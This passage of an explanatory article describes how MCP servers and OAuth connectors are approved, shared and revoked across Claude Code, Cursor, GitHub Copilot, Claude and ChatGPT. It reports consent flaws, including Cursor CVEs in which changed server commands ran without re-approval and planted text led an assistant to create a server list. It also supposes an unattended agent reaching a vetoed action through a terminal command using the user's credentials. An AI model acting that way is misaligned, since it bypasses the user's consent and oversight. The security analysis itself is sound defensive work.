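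To add a copied entry to Claude Code, the user passes it to a command, sometimes after a small edit. For example, an entry with a web address must state its connection type, since Claude Code treats an entry without one as a local program. By default, the command adds the server at local scope. Claude Code asks for approval only for project-scope servers, so running the command counts as consent, and the user needs to read the entry before pasting it. If she adds the entry to .mcp.json and commits it, her colleagues get the trust and approval questions described above.

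In Cursor, the user saves the block in a file named mcp.json and restarts the program. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu found in their report on Cursor that it asks for approval of each new entry. Before version 3.6, it also asked by default before the model used a server's tools. Since that version, its default mode runs tools on an allowlist immediately and sends other calls to a safety classifier, so a newly copied server's tools may run without a person seeing each call.

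Claude Code can also import servers from Claude Desktop on macOS and Windows Subsystem for Linux. It lists the servers in Claude Desktop's configuration file, and the user picks which ones to import. This is a new decision, though a quick one, since she has presumably used these servers before. If a name is already taken, Claude Code adds a number to the imported server's name, as in "server_1", and leaves the existing server unchanged. Because the names differ, permission rules written for the existing server's tools don't apply to the imported server.

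Plugins require the least approval from the user. A plugin is a package of extensions for Claude Code that can include MCP servers, and Claude Code starts those servers automatically once the user enables the plugin. The approval prompt for .mcp.json files doesn't cover them, so enabling the plugin counts as consent. The user can switch off individual servers afterwards. To check what a plugin's local server runs, the user has to find and read the plugin's files on disk, because the command that displays a server's details hides the plugin's values in case they contain credentials.

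According to Soldani, enabling a plugin can do more than add tools. It can also make programs available on the user's command line, start background processes, and replace the main session's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. He recommends treating plugins as software dependencies, with the same checks a company would apply to any outside code it ships. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), since 6 November users must accept a trust dialog for any extra folder added to a session before that folder can register a plugin marketplace, a catalogue from which users install plugins.

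### Cursor's approval that outlasted the entry

All these questions come before a server first runs. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported a flaw in how Cursor handled later changes. Cursor asked the user to approve a project's server only once and tied that approval to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command under that name, Cursor ran the new command without warning the user or asking again.

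Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *CVE-2025-54136* that they told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July and that Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The flaw affected version 1.2.4 and earlier. MITRE published the public record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), on 1 August, and Check Point published its own account on 5 August.

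The record lists the flaw's severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed write access either to a branch of the repository the user was working on or to files on the user's machine, so an outsider could not exploit the flaw directly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 4 August.

Cursor's release notes for version 1.3 didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the release themselves. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered the approval prompt, and that the change could not take effect until the user answered.

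Two other Cursor flaws from the same period affected the same consent step. In the first, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, the assistant needed approval to edit a sensitive settings file but not to create one. If no server list existed, text planted by an outsider could lead the assistant to create one without approval. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9. The second, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*, involved links that install a server. The approval dialog didn't show the full command, so even a careful user might not know what she was approving. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

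### Whether consent covers a name, exact contents or a publisher

Tying consent to a server's name is weak protection, because whoever writes the command also chooses the name. Cursor did this, and the security tester Elliot Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that Claude Code 2.1.63, from early 2026, did too. It recorded only the name of an approved project server and did not ask again when the rest of the entry changed. Claude Code is now more than 250 version numbers past that release, so current releases may behave differently.

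Anthropic closed Belt's report without treating it as a vulnerability. It reasoned that anyone who can change a project's .mcp.json already has significant trust within the project, and that a user who trusts a project is trusting its files to stay sound. On this view, a user who consents to a folder also consents to whatever it contains later. Other companies have taken a similar position. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes trust that persists after a project's files change in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI. According to Antunovic's article of the same title, all three companies closed the report without a fix.

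Anthropic's argument has considerable merit, because a developer who pulls in a colleague's changes will usually build and run the code, and a malicious colleague could put the same command in a build script. But Claude Code asks about a folder's servers separately, which it would have little reason to do if trusting the folder covered everything it may later contain. A user who has read and approved a particular command would reasonably expect her approval to apply to that command. Unlike a build script, an approved local server starts when she opens a session, even if she only wants to read her colleague's changes before deciding whether to run them.

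Tying consent to the exact contents of an entry fixes this and is easy to implement. Belt suggests storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry, and asking again when it no longer matches. The number of extra questions users face depends on how often the list changes. If a team edits its list twice a month and every edit leads to one question, each developer answers two extra questions a month, probably fewer than the tool-call prompts she sees in a day.

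Asking about an added space seems wasteful, however, and people who are usually asked about trivial changes learn to click yes. An application could compare the command, its inputs, the address and the variables instead of the raw text, and show the user what has changed, as Belt also proposes. At least one user has complained about needless questions. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, he reported as a bug that Cursor kept asking about tools he had already allowed. His complaint was about tool calls, not changed entries, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a rare and specific question.

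Unattended runs are harder because nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. If an entry has changed since someone approved it, the application must either refuse to load the server, which may break an overnight job, or load it anyway. Refusing is the safer default for a project that accepts changes from strangers, but a team that tightly controls its repository may reasonably prefer the job to finish.

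Even an exact match covers only the entry, not the program it points to. Cursor's sample entry uses npx, a tool that downloads and runs a software package, and names the package without a version. If the package's maker publishes a new release, the developer's machine may run different code even though the entry hasn't changed. Naming a specific version in the entry reduces this risk. A remote server's entry contains little more than an address, and the operator can change the server's tools at any time. When a server sends notice of such a change during an interactive session, Claude Code fetches the new list of tools without reconnecting. A user's rule allowing all of that server's tools also covers the new ones.

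With consent to a publisher, the user or her company decides to trust whoever maintains a plugin or server, and accepts future updates without reviewing each one. Cursor's shared team servers work roughly this way, since an administrator's edit changes the settings for every teammate. The name that users see must therefore reliably identify the publisher. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic made names more reliable for plugin marketplaces that an administrator has declared, by preventing anyone from adding a marketplace under the same name from another source. The remaining risk is that the publisher, or someone who takes over its account, ships a bad update to everyone who consented.

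A committed server list has no publisher in this sense, because everyone with write access is an author, and most of them never agreed to take responsibility for what it starts on other people's machines. Approving its exact contents works better, with users asked again when the command, address or variables change. Plugins change often and are too large for most users to read, so trusting their publisher is more realistic, provided someone has checked who the publisher is.

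## GitHub Copilot: one agent runtime behind an editor, a terminal and an app

Claude Code and Cursor can read similar server lists, but each runs its own agent. Copilot, the assistant from Microsoft's code-hosting service GitHub, runs in several programs that share an agent. The editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the terminal program Copilot CLI and the separate Copilot app all use one agent runtime, the Copilot SDK, according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*. So a tool that a user sets up once can appear in all three.

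Older versions of VS Code ran the agent inside the editor. VS Code's *Agent Host architecture* describes the new design, in which a separate process, the Agent Host, runs the agent and keeps its sessions. The editor's chat panel is only a client that displays a session and passes on the user's requests. VS Code's *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (2026) explains that several clients can connect to the same session.

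As a result, closing the editor window no longer reliably stops an agent, as it did in the older design. The work can continue as long as the Agent Host is running, so the user has to stop the task itself. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* gives February 2027 as the removal date for the older design. Microsoft's notes for version 1.145, released on 4 November and reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), confirm that new sessions use the shared runtime by default. VS Code calls the older design the "Local harness", which is misleading because both designs can run on the user's machine and both can use a model that runs elsewhere.

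### Four ways to give Copilot a tool

An MCP server can reach the shared runtime by four routes, which differ in who keeps the settings and how far the tool spreads.

| Route | Where the settings are | Who supplies the credentials | Which products then have the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot connector | With GitHub, under the user's account | GitHub manages the sign-in | Supported Copilot products where the user signs in with that account |
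| Native configuration | A file in the user's Copilot folder, or .mcp.json in the project | The user, on each machine | Compatible Copilot products that read the file |
| Agent plugin | In the plugin, which its publisher writes | The user, on each machine | Compatible Copilot products with the plugin installed |
| Editor forwarding | In the editor's own files or an extension | The user, through the editor or the machine | Copilot sessions connected to that editor |

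Connectors, which are still in preview, need the least work from the user. GitHub sets up the connection to a supported service, and the user has no server to install. Because the connection belongs to her account, it should be there when she signs in on a new laptop. She can remove it by disconnecting the service.

Native configuration is a file that the runtime reads without help from the editor. The personal version, mcp-config.json, is in the .copilot folder in the user's home folder. VS Code's menus call this destination "Copilot Global", but according to VS Code's setup guide, it covers only the Copilot products on one machine. If the developer adds her issue tracker there from the editor, Copilot CLI can use it too. She can limit which of the server's tools she shares by setting a filter in its entry. The sample entry's filter is an asterisk, which allows every tool, including one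 for deleting issues.

The project version is .mcp.json at the top of the project folder, which Claude Code also reads, so a colleague who commits a server list for one assistant may also be configuring the other. Claude Code normally asks about the servers separately from project trust, but VS Code can start them as soon as the user trusts the project, according to VS Code's security guide, which recommends reading the server commands first. The command for resetting trust in individual servers doesn't affect these servers, because they inherit their trust from the project.

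Copilot's plugins, like Claude Code's, can include servers. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Agent Plugins 1.0 was generally available in VS Code, Copilot CLI, the SDK and the Copilot app. The servers load through the plugin and are not copied into the editor's settings, so the user only has to remove the plugin. If the user's organisation requires the plugin, however, the uninstall button is inactive for both the plugin and its servers.

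Editor forwarding is mostly for servers that people set up for VS Code itself. A developer may list one in .vscode/mcp.json, a project file in VS Code's own format, or install an extension that registers one. The editor, not the runtime, reads that file and passes on the entries that qualify, so a Copilot CLI session with no editor connected doesn't receive them. A server that an extension registers also needs the editor and the extension to be running.

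### What each machine still has to supply

Sharing a server's settings with another machine doesn't give that machine everything the server needs. Suppose the developer's personal list includes Playwright, a local server that operates a web browser, and she copies the list to a remote machine and starts a session there. Playwright then runs on the remote machine, which needs its own copy of Node.js, the software Playwright runs on. If an entry refers to an access key by the name of an environment variable, the remote machine has to supply the value, because setting it in a terminal on her laptop has no effect.

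Even on one machine, clients that share a server entry may not share a sign-in. When a server requires OAuth, the standard method of signing in through a browser, the connected client handles the sign-in. VS Code stores the resulting credentials itself rather than in the runtime's keychain, so the developer may find her tracker listed in Copilot CLI but have to sign in again.

Keys that she has typed into the editor are harder to move. An entry in VS Code's own format can ask for a key when the server first starts, and the editor then stores the key securely. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* states that the editor won't forward such an entry. The editor rejects it before looking up the stored key, so saving the key earlier by starting the server in the older design doesn't help. An extension's stored secrets don't reach natively configured servers automatically either.

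This default is sensible for security because a key that the user gave to one program doesn't become available to another without her knowledge. But the portable format has no prompt for secrets, and the form for editing its entries writes whatever the user enters into the file. A user who has just lost the prompt may well paste her key into the form, and if the file is the project's .mcp.json, she may commit it with the key inside. The reference tells users to enter a variable's name instead of the key.

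The folders open in the editor also don't determine which folders a server is told it may use. An application can give a server a list of folders as its working area, which MCP calls roots. In the older design, the editor sent the server its open folders and an update whenever they changed. With native configuration, the runtime makes its own connection to the server, and *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns server authors not to infer the roots from the editor's folders. The roots may also differ from the folder in which the server or the agent is running. A file server written for the older design could therefore look in the wrong folder, or look anywhere if it receives no list. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated roots, so new servers need another way to determine their working area.

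The portable format also lacks the setting in VS Code's own format that places an individual server in a sandbox. A user who rewrites a sandboxed server's entry so that Copilot CLI can read it loses that restriction unless she recreates it by other means.

### How the shared runtime handles approval

In the older design, a server's author can influence whether the user sees a prompt. Labeling a tool as read-only affects whether VS Code asks for confirmation by default before running it. Another label, for tools that deal with outside content, affects whether VS Code asks the user to review the result.

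According to VS Code's guidance for the shared runtime, tool authors should not assume that every call prompts the user or that a read-only label skips approval. Whether a call prompts depends on the session's permission level, the organisation's policy and the approvals already in place. Not relying on the label alone is an improvement, since it is only the author's claim about the tool. However, tools without the label can also run without a prompt. For example, a tool that deletes issues runs without asking if the user has chosen a permissive level.

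VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three permission levels for Copilot sessions. Manual permissions, the default, prompts the user about any action that the user's settings or the runtime don't already allow. Assisted permissions uses a language model to judge each call and prompts the user only about calls the model doesn't approve. With Allow all, every call runs without a prompt.

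The new prompts also do less than the old ones in two respects. Some of the older dialogs let the user correct a call's inputs before running it, for example by changing the project name on an issue. In Copilot sessions the ordinary tool and terminal prompts are read-only, so the user has to refuse the call and tell the agent what to change. The other loss, which probably matters more, is a check on fetched web pages. The older editor could ask for approval before contacting the site and again before the page's text entered the conversation, which gave the user a chance to notice planted text before the model read it. Copilot's built-in fetch tool has only the first of these checks.

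The runtime can also skip an approval prompt that a user has asked for. If she writes a rule that a certain terminal command always needs her approval, the runtime may still approve the command before checking her rules, either because it classifies the command as read-only or because the command runs in a sandbox. But the shared runtime enforces some sandbox and permission rules that the older design ignores, which matters to companies that set such rules. Neither design is stricter in every case, so a team that moves between them needs to test the approval prompts it relies on.

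### What Autopilot does with a server's question

Autopilot lets Copilot's agent work unsupervised. The agent retries after errors and continues until it judges the task complete. GitHub (2026) previewed Autopilot in the spring as one of three permission levels. In the shared runtime it is now a mode, which the user picks from a different menu.

VS Code's documentation is inconsistent about whether Autopilot approves all tools automatically. The approvals page says it does, "like Allow all", but the security guide says that Autopilot "controls continued work, not the permission level". Someone who read only the guide could reasonably expect to still get approval prompts in Autopilot with Manual permissions. The approvals page is more specific, so it is safer to assume that Autopilot approves everything.

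Autopilot also replies automatically when the agent asks a question that would hold up the work, but it handles questions from servers differently. Suppose the tracker uses elicitation to ask the developer before posting in a project that customers can read. In an ordinary Copilot session, she sees the question and answers it. In Autopilot, the runtime cancels the question. If the question arrives when the agent isn't working on a request, the runtime declines it.

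Cancelling is the right choice, since the alternative is to send the tracker consent that nobody gave. The tracker's operator still has to write the server correctly. VS Code tells authors to handle both outcomes "without continuing the action that needs input", but a badly written server could ignore the cancellation and publish the post anyway. A well-written server won't publish when nobody is there to answer the question, so the operator can let Autopilot create ordinary issues and be fairly confident that it won't post to customers.

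The veto covers only that call. Autopilot has an instruction to finish the job, and the model may have another way to do it, such as a terminal command that uses the developer's credentials for the tracker. No question from the server would stop that command, but the tracker's limits on her account would still apply.

Autopilot and Allow all both skip the approval prompts, but Autopilot is the only mode that VS Code lists as cancelling questions from servers. A user who chooses Allow all and stays at her desk should therefore still see the tracker's warning. Allow all is the better option for someone who is tired of routine prompts but willing to answer an occasional question from a service.

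### Servers configured in other applications

VS Code can also find servers that the user has set up in Claude Desktop, Copilot CLI, Cursor and the code editor Windsurf, through the setting chat.mcp.discovery.enabled. Discovery is on by default only for Copilot CLI, so servers from the other products don't appear through this setting until the user turns those sources on. GitHub's instructions for reusing Claude Desktop's servers present the setting as a single on-off switch, but VS Code's current reference has a separate property for each source.

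When VS Code finds one of Claude Desktop's servers, it may still show the user a trust prompt before the server starts, because it keeps separate trust decisions for servers that come from outside the project. VS Code's approval rules then apply to individual tool calls, regardless of what the user has allowed in Claude Desktop. Instead of having the editor look for servers automatically, the user can make a more deliberate choice by importing the configuration through the menu for adding a server.

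Copilot sessions read Copilot CLI's server file themselves, so the discovery setting doesn't change how they receive servers. A user who switches off discovery to keep her terminal tools out of the editor will still have them in the editor's default kind of session. Turning off automatic server starts in the editor also doesn't stop a Copilot session from starting the servers it manages itself. To remove a tool from these sessions, the user has to disable it in the Copilot configuration or delete its entry there.

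### One place to configure, several levels of oversight

The best argument for the shared runtime is that people forget what they have connected. With separate lists, a developer who stops trusting a server has to find its entry in every product, and she may miss the one in the terminal. With a shared file she deletes one entry per machine, and with a connector she disconnects one account. Stopping the server is not enough, since a later request can start it again, and clearing saved approvals leaves her credentials valid at the service.

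However, the products don't always supervise a shared tool in the same way. Suppose the developer adds the tracker to her personal Copilot file, uses it in the editor's chat panel with Manual permissions, and gets used to checking each post. She then opens the Agents window, VS Code's screen for managing several sessions, and starts one in a worktree, a second working copy of the project that keeps the agent's edits apart from her own. Worktree sessions always use Allow all, so the agent can now post or delete issues in the same tracker without asking her. The worktree protects her code but not the tracker because, as the security guide notes, it doesn't limit access to external services.

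Settings for more powerful tools can also carry over between sessions. Copilot's "computer use" feature, which lets an agent operate desktop applications, is off by default, and the user turns it on from a chat. According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, it then stays on across chats and also applies to Copilot CLI on that computer. Deselecting an editor tool may also change other sessions on the same machine.

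VS Code has kept some approvals from spreading between local and remote sessions. When a user chooses to always allow a terminal command on her laptop, that approval doesn't apply in remote sessions, and an approval she gives in a remote session doesn't change her laptop's settings. For example, permission to delete temporary files on a disposable test machine doesn't carry over to her laptop.

GitHub warns that its cloud agent, which works on a repository without the user's machine, will use the tools of any MCP server configured for it without asking for approval. Repository administrators can set up these servers, so a tool in a developer's personal file doesn't automatically become available to the agent. The agent also can't use remote servers that rely on OAuth. But if an administrator copies a server entry that worked well in the editor, where a person may have checked each call, the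 cloud agent will use its tools without that check.

These details come from the companies' own documentation, which describes intended behaviour, and VS Code advises server authors to test an actual tool call in each product. Before adding a tool to the shared file, it is sensible to consider how an agent could use it in the least supervised session that can reach it. For the tracker, that is a worktree session on Allow all. If the developer would be uncomfortable with an agent deleting issues there, she can use the entry's filter to leave out the deletion tool, or sign in with an account that the tracker doesn't allow to delete anything. The account limit is stronger because it also covers anything the agent does with that account from the terminal.

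## Remote services: whose account the agent uses and who can withdraw it

How well the issue tracker's account limits protect people depends on which account the agent uses. It also matters who can revoke the agent's access to that account, because removing a tool from an assistant often leaves the access in place.

### From the "Connect" button to a tool call

Many remote servers sign users in through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act at a service without learning the user's password. When the developer connects her assistant to the tracker, an authorization server checks who she is and issues the access token, and the tracker's MCP server offers the tools. The tracker's maker can run both servers or use another company's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps for connecting.

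1. The application sends the tracker a request without a token. The tracker refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server. The refusal should also list the permissions the request needs, which OAuth calls scopes.
2. The application looks up the authorization server, records its official name (the issuer) and obtains a client ID, which tells the authorization server which application is asking.
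3. The application makes up a one-time secret and opens the developer's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the permissions it wants, the address of the MCP server where it will use the token, and a fingerprint of the secret.
4. The developer signs in and sees the consent screen, which lists the permissions. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the application with a temporary code.
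5. The application checks which issuer the code came from, then sends the code and the secret to the authorization server. Someone who had intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
6. The authorization server returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens without asking her again.

If the model asks to create an issue a week later, the application attaches the token to the call. The tracker has to check that the token is valid, carries the right permissions, and was issued by the authorization server for this particular MCP server. Without this last check, a dishonest server could collect the tokens its users send and try them at other services. MCP servers must therefore not accept or pass on tokens meant for anyone else.

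The developer consents once, before she knows what the agent will do with the access. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, while an agent may keep working across several systems long after the user's last message. Refresh tokens make this possible, but they also prolong access that she approved in a few seconds.

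The token can also allow more than the task requires. Applications are supposed to request only the permissions they need, but they rely on the server to list them. If a connector doesn't list them, Anthropic says Claude requests the permissions that the authorization server publishes, which may be more than the connector needs. If the agent later attempts something the token doesn't cover, the tracker's response can identify the missing permission, and the application sends the developer through the consent screen again. The application requests the new permission together with all the earlier ones, so a token's permissions tend to grow with use.

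Claude Code users can limit an agent's access to a remote service by listing the permitted scopes in the server's configuration entry. If they allow only reading on an issue tracker, a call to create an issue fails with a message that names the missing permission. According to Anthropic, signing in again doesn't help until someone adds that permission to the list. Limiting the scopes is stronger than telling the application to ask before writing, because the token can't be used to write.

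### Acting as the user, as itself or through a shared account

An agent can use the account of the person who gives it work, an account of its own, or a shared service account that handles many people's requests. A remote service can log only what it receives, so the choice of account also determines what the service's log can show.

| The agent acts as | What it can reach | What the service's log can show |
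|---|---|---|
| The user | Whatever she can reach, within the token's permissions | Her name, and possibly the application's |
| Itself | Whatever the agent's own account can reach | The agent's name, but not who gave it the task |
| A shared service account | Whatever that account can reach, whoever is asking | The same account name for everyone |

When the agent uses the developer's account, her name appears on the issue it creates. The authorization server can identify which application obtained the token, so the tracker could record that the issue came through an assistant. If it doesn't, nobody can tell from the tracker's log whether she wrote the issue herself.

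Giving the agent its own account removes this ambiguity. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* describes agents with their own Microsoft 365 account, directory profile and place in the organisation chart. (Copilot Studio is a product for building agents, separate from GitHub Copilot.) An administrator can disable such an account without locking out a person. But if ten employees give the agent work, the company can't tell from the service's log alone which of them asked for a deletion, and would have to match the log against the assistant provider's records. Anthropic logs the inputs and results of connector calls, and OpenAI records all app calls in its compliance logs.

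A shared account is the easiest kind to set up, but it also makes the agent's use of the service hardest to supervise. If the account can open the salary folder, an employee who can't open it herself may be able to have the agent read it for her. Closing her own account at the service wouldn't stop this, and cancelling the shared credential would also cut off all her colleagues.

Even the right credential setting may cover only part of the connection between an agent and the data it uses. In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent decides whether each tool runs with the end user's credentials, which is the default, or the builder's. StackOne, which sells this kind of connection, points out that the setting governs only the sign-in to the MCP server. If that server fetches data from the personnel system Workday, it may use its own account. The employee would then appear in the server's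 log, but a service account would appear in Workday's.

### A tool list without an account behind it

In *Copilot Studio*, Mariano Gomez (2026) describes building a demonstration order-processing system for a conference, with one coordinating agent and three specialists for sales, finance and inventory. The specialists share an MCP server that has eight tools and checks no account. Copilot Studio lets the sales agent use four of the tools and the other two specialists two each. The finance agent can't look up stock, even if planted text contains an instruction to do so, because that tool isn't on its list.

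Gomez then searched the server's code for a check that enforced these limits and found none. The server didn't require a key or token, and the connector's definition contained no sign-in method. He had put the server online through a tunnel that allowed anonymous access, so while the tunnel was open, anyone with the address could call all eight tools. Copilot Studio had enforced the lists as documented, but the lists restrict only its own agents.

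The protocol permits such a server because authorization in MCP is optional. Gomez's case is a single demonstration with invented business data, so it can't show how many companies have made the same mistake with real data. He has published the code, so others can check his account. For any limit on a tool, he suggests asking "who enforces this when the caller is not the agent?"

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server can enforce the limit itself by restricting each role to particular tables and fields, and it applies these rules to every tool. But its standard tools are general, such as one for reading records. Without the rules, an agent with this tool can read every table the server exposes, which is more than Gomez's narrow tools allowed. Gomez recommends combining the server's rules with custom tools for single jobs, such as calculating how much credit a customer has used.

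### Connectors in Claude and ChatGPT

With connectors, the assistant's provider holds the token instead of the user's machine. GitHub similarly manages the sign-in for Copilot's connectors. Anthropic and OpenAI document this differently.

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the token is | Anthropic's token vault, encrypted | Not stated in OpenAI's guide to connecting accounts |
| Which of the provider's apps can use the connection | Claude on the web, desktop and phone, Cowork and Claude Code | ChatGPT and, for some services, Codex |
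| The user's controls | Turn a connector on for a conversation; have Claude always ask before using a particular tool | Up to four permission levels, which can differ between connected accounts |
| The administrator's controls | Allow, require approval for or block each tool or type of tool | Make an app available or not; on some plans, also limit it by role |

Anthropic says that its software retrieves tokens from the vault to carry out users' requests, and that the company restricts and logs staff access. Extensions that run locally in Claude Desktop instead store their credentials on the device. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* covers sign-in and disconnection but not token storage. OpenAI presumably keeps refresh tokens on its own systems, since its *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* warns that users may have to sign in again if the server's settings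 don't allow token renewal.

A single connection works in several of Anthropic's apps. After the developer connects the tracker in her browser, she can use it from her phone the next time she logs in there. According to Anthropic, requests to custom connectors, which users add by web address, come from its cloud even when she is working in Claude Desktop. The requests therefore reach the tracker from Anthropic's network address instead of her laptop's, so a company can't limit the connector to its office network by checking the address requests come from.

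Claude Code can use the connectors in her Claude account, but it can also connect to the same tracker directly. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then runs its own OAuth sign-in on her machine and identifies itself separately from the hosted apps. She may then have two tokens for one tracker account, one in Anthropic's vault and one on her laptop, and withdrawing one leaves the other working. OpenAI's connections can also serve more than one product. OpenAI lists GitLab, a code-hosting service, as available in both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

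ChatGPT has the more detailed settings for an individual user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything.
- Allow read actions: it reads freely and asks before making changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: it also approves changes that OpenAI's system rates as low-risk. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
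- Allow all actions: it asks about nothing. Users can't choose this as their general default, but it may be available for a single app or account.

In Claude, the finer controls over reading and writing belong mainly to organisations, and employees can't override them. On Enterprise plans, an employee's role can also have its own limits, and Claude applies whichever is stricter, the organisation's limits or the role's.

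None of these settings changes what the token allows. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* lists the permissions ChatGPT requests, which for the issue tracker Linear are "read and write". A user who then selects "Allow read actions" tells ChatGPT to ask before changing her issues, but OpenAI still has a token that can change them. With Google's apps, she can't refuse the write permissions on the consent screen and can only select fewer apps, because ChatGPT requires her to approve every permission it requests for the apps she selects.

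By Gomez's test, ChatGPT's permission levels and Claude's tool restrictions limit the assistant but not the account. They still stop the most likely accident, in which the assistant misreads a request or follows planted text. But they wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the token, and a fault in the provider's software could bypass them.

### What changed in July 2026

An assistant with many connectors deals with many authorization servers, some of which may be hostile. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several ways the version of MCP released in July 2026 tightened the sign-in process. Three of them affect who can obtain a token and which application receives it.

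Applications must now check the issuer, the authorization server that a sign-in reply comes from. Without this check, a hostile authorization server could have the developer sign in at an honest service and then trick her application into sending the resulting code to the wrong place. The application records the issuer it expects before it opens the browser. If the issuer named in the reply differs by even one character, the application must stop before it sends the code anywhere. However, authorization servers are only recommended (SHOULD), not required, to include their name in the reply. If the honest server leaves it out, the application may have nothing to compare and will continue. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a future version. Claude Code's newer connection software already rejects any sign-in whose reply names an unexpected issuer.

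Applications must also keep their own credentials tied to the authorization server that issued them. These credentials are a client ID and sometimes a secret, which identify the application and are separate from the user's token. If the tracker's document names a new authorization server, the application has to register there from scratch instead of presenting its old credentials. Otherwise, someone who had tampered with the document could collect the application's secret.

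The third change is to how an application gets its client ID. Under dynamic client registration, the application registers with each authorization server it meets and receives a new ID. The authorization server has little evidence that a program calling itself Claude comes from Anthropic. The preferred method is now a client ID metadata document. The application's maker publishes a description at a web address, and the address serves as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the description and checks that the code will go to a destination listed there. An impostor that copies Claude's name still can't easily publish a document on Anthropic's website. The method works less well for programs such as Claude Code that receive the code on the user's machine, because a malicious program there could listen at the same local address.

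Dynamic registration is now deprecated, though the maintainers' policy is to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months. The transition has already left some users without either method. In August, InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reported that Claude Desktop, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Cursor couldn't yet connect to Microsoft's new server for its software development service. The server relies on Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations, which supported neither dynamic registration nor metadata documents. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that the new version would let MCP servers connect to systems like Entra "without workarounds". The operator of the sign-in system can evidently block an assistant even when the user, the assistant's maker and the protocol would all allow it to connect.

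Tabata stresses that none of these ideas is new to OAuth, and that the July version mostly explains how to apply them when one application deals with many services. These ideas make it more likely that the right application gets the right token. But the developer can still approve more than she meant to, because the consent screen and its permissions haven't changed.

### When the employer consents for everyone

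It is debatable whether each employee should be the one to consent when the data belongs to the company. An employee may not know which permissions a server needs, and when she leaves, someone has to find every service she connected. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that lets the company decide instead, through its identity provider, the system staff use to sign in to work applications.

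The developer signs in to the assistant with her company account, and the assistant keeps proof of that sign-in. When it needs the tracker, it sends the proof to the identity provider, which checks the company's policy, for example whether she belongs to the engineering group. If the policy allows access, the identity provider issues a signed statement addressed to the tracker's authorization server, which exchanges it for an ordinary access token. The developer never sees a consent screen. If the policy doesn't allow access, the assistant gets no token.

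The statement identifies the developer, so the agent can still act as her and the tracker's log can still show her name. Her access can also change with her roles and groups when she moves to another department or leaves, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

The extension's documentation states that withdrawing an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately in all applications. This is clearly true for new tokens. But in the process the documentation describes, the assistant sends its access token directly to the server, without checking with the identity provider each time. A dismissed employee's token might therefore keep working until it expires, unless the tracker also cancels it. A company that needs an immediate cut-off should ask how long each service's tokens last.

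According to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), the extension became stable in June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic has since added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and VS Code has added it too. The assistant, the identity provider and the service all have to support the extension, so at many companies some connections will work this way and others will still depend on each employee.

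Removing the consent screen often takes away the only place where the employee would see a list of what the assistant can do with her account. The screen isn't much of a safeguard if most people click through it, but a company that removes it should at least tell staff which connections they have.

Central control also covers only the company's own assistant accounts. An employee could try to connect her work account at the tracker to a personal Claude account, where the employer's tool restrictions don't apply. Owners of Claude Enterprise plans can block this for services on their verified domains. OpenAI offers a similar restriction for some apps on request, but it doesn't automatically end existing connections.

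### Deleting a token and cancelling it

If the developer removes the tracker's server to end Claude Code's access, Claude Code deletes the tokens and client registration it stored for that server. It doesn't tell the authorization server to cancel the tokens, so a stolen or backed-up copy would still work. A copied refresh token is the greater risk because whoever has it can keep getting new access tokens.

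To cancel the tokens, she has to run Claude Code's logout command for that server before she removes it, because Claude Code needs the stored tokens to request their cancellation. The authorization server also has to support revocation. If she removed the server without logging out, she can look for the assistant in the tracker's settings, since many services list connected applications there.

| What the user does | Effect on the provider's or application's copy | Effect at the service |
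|---|---|---|
| Removes a server from Claude Code | Deletes it | None |
| Logs out in Claude Code, then removes the server | Deletes it | Cancels the tokens, if the service supports this |
| Disconnects a connector in Claude | Deletes it | Not stated; she can also revoke access at the service |
| Lowers a permission level in ChatGPT | None | None |
| Disconnects an account in ChatGPT | Stops ChatGPT's access through that account | Not stated; the service may have its own unlinking control |

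For most people, deletion is enough, because nobody else has a copy. Cancellation matters after a laptop theft or a suspected break-in, because someone else may then have one. It is also the only step that works even if the assistant's provider hasn't deleted everything it should.

Neither step helps if the service doesn't require a token. At a server like Gomez's, for example, the user would have nothing to revoke. When a server rejects an old token that Claude Code can't renew, Claude Code retries once without a token. If the server answers, its tools remain available even though the user is signed out.

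Withdrawing access also doesn't by itself remove data the agent has already fetched. OpenAI warns that disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete conversations, saved files or memories that contain information from it. Disconnecting one account may leave other connections active, including any that an administrator manages for the whole workspace.

### Asana's server and other companies' data

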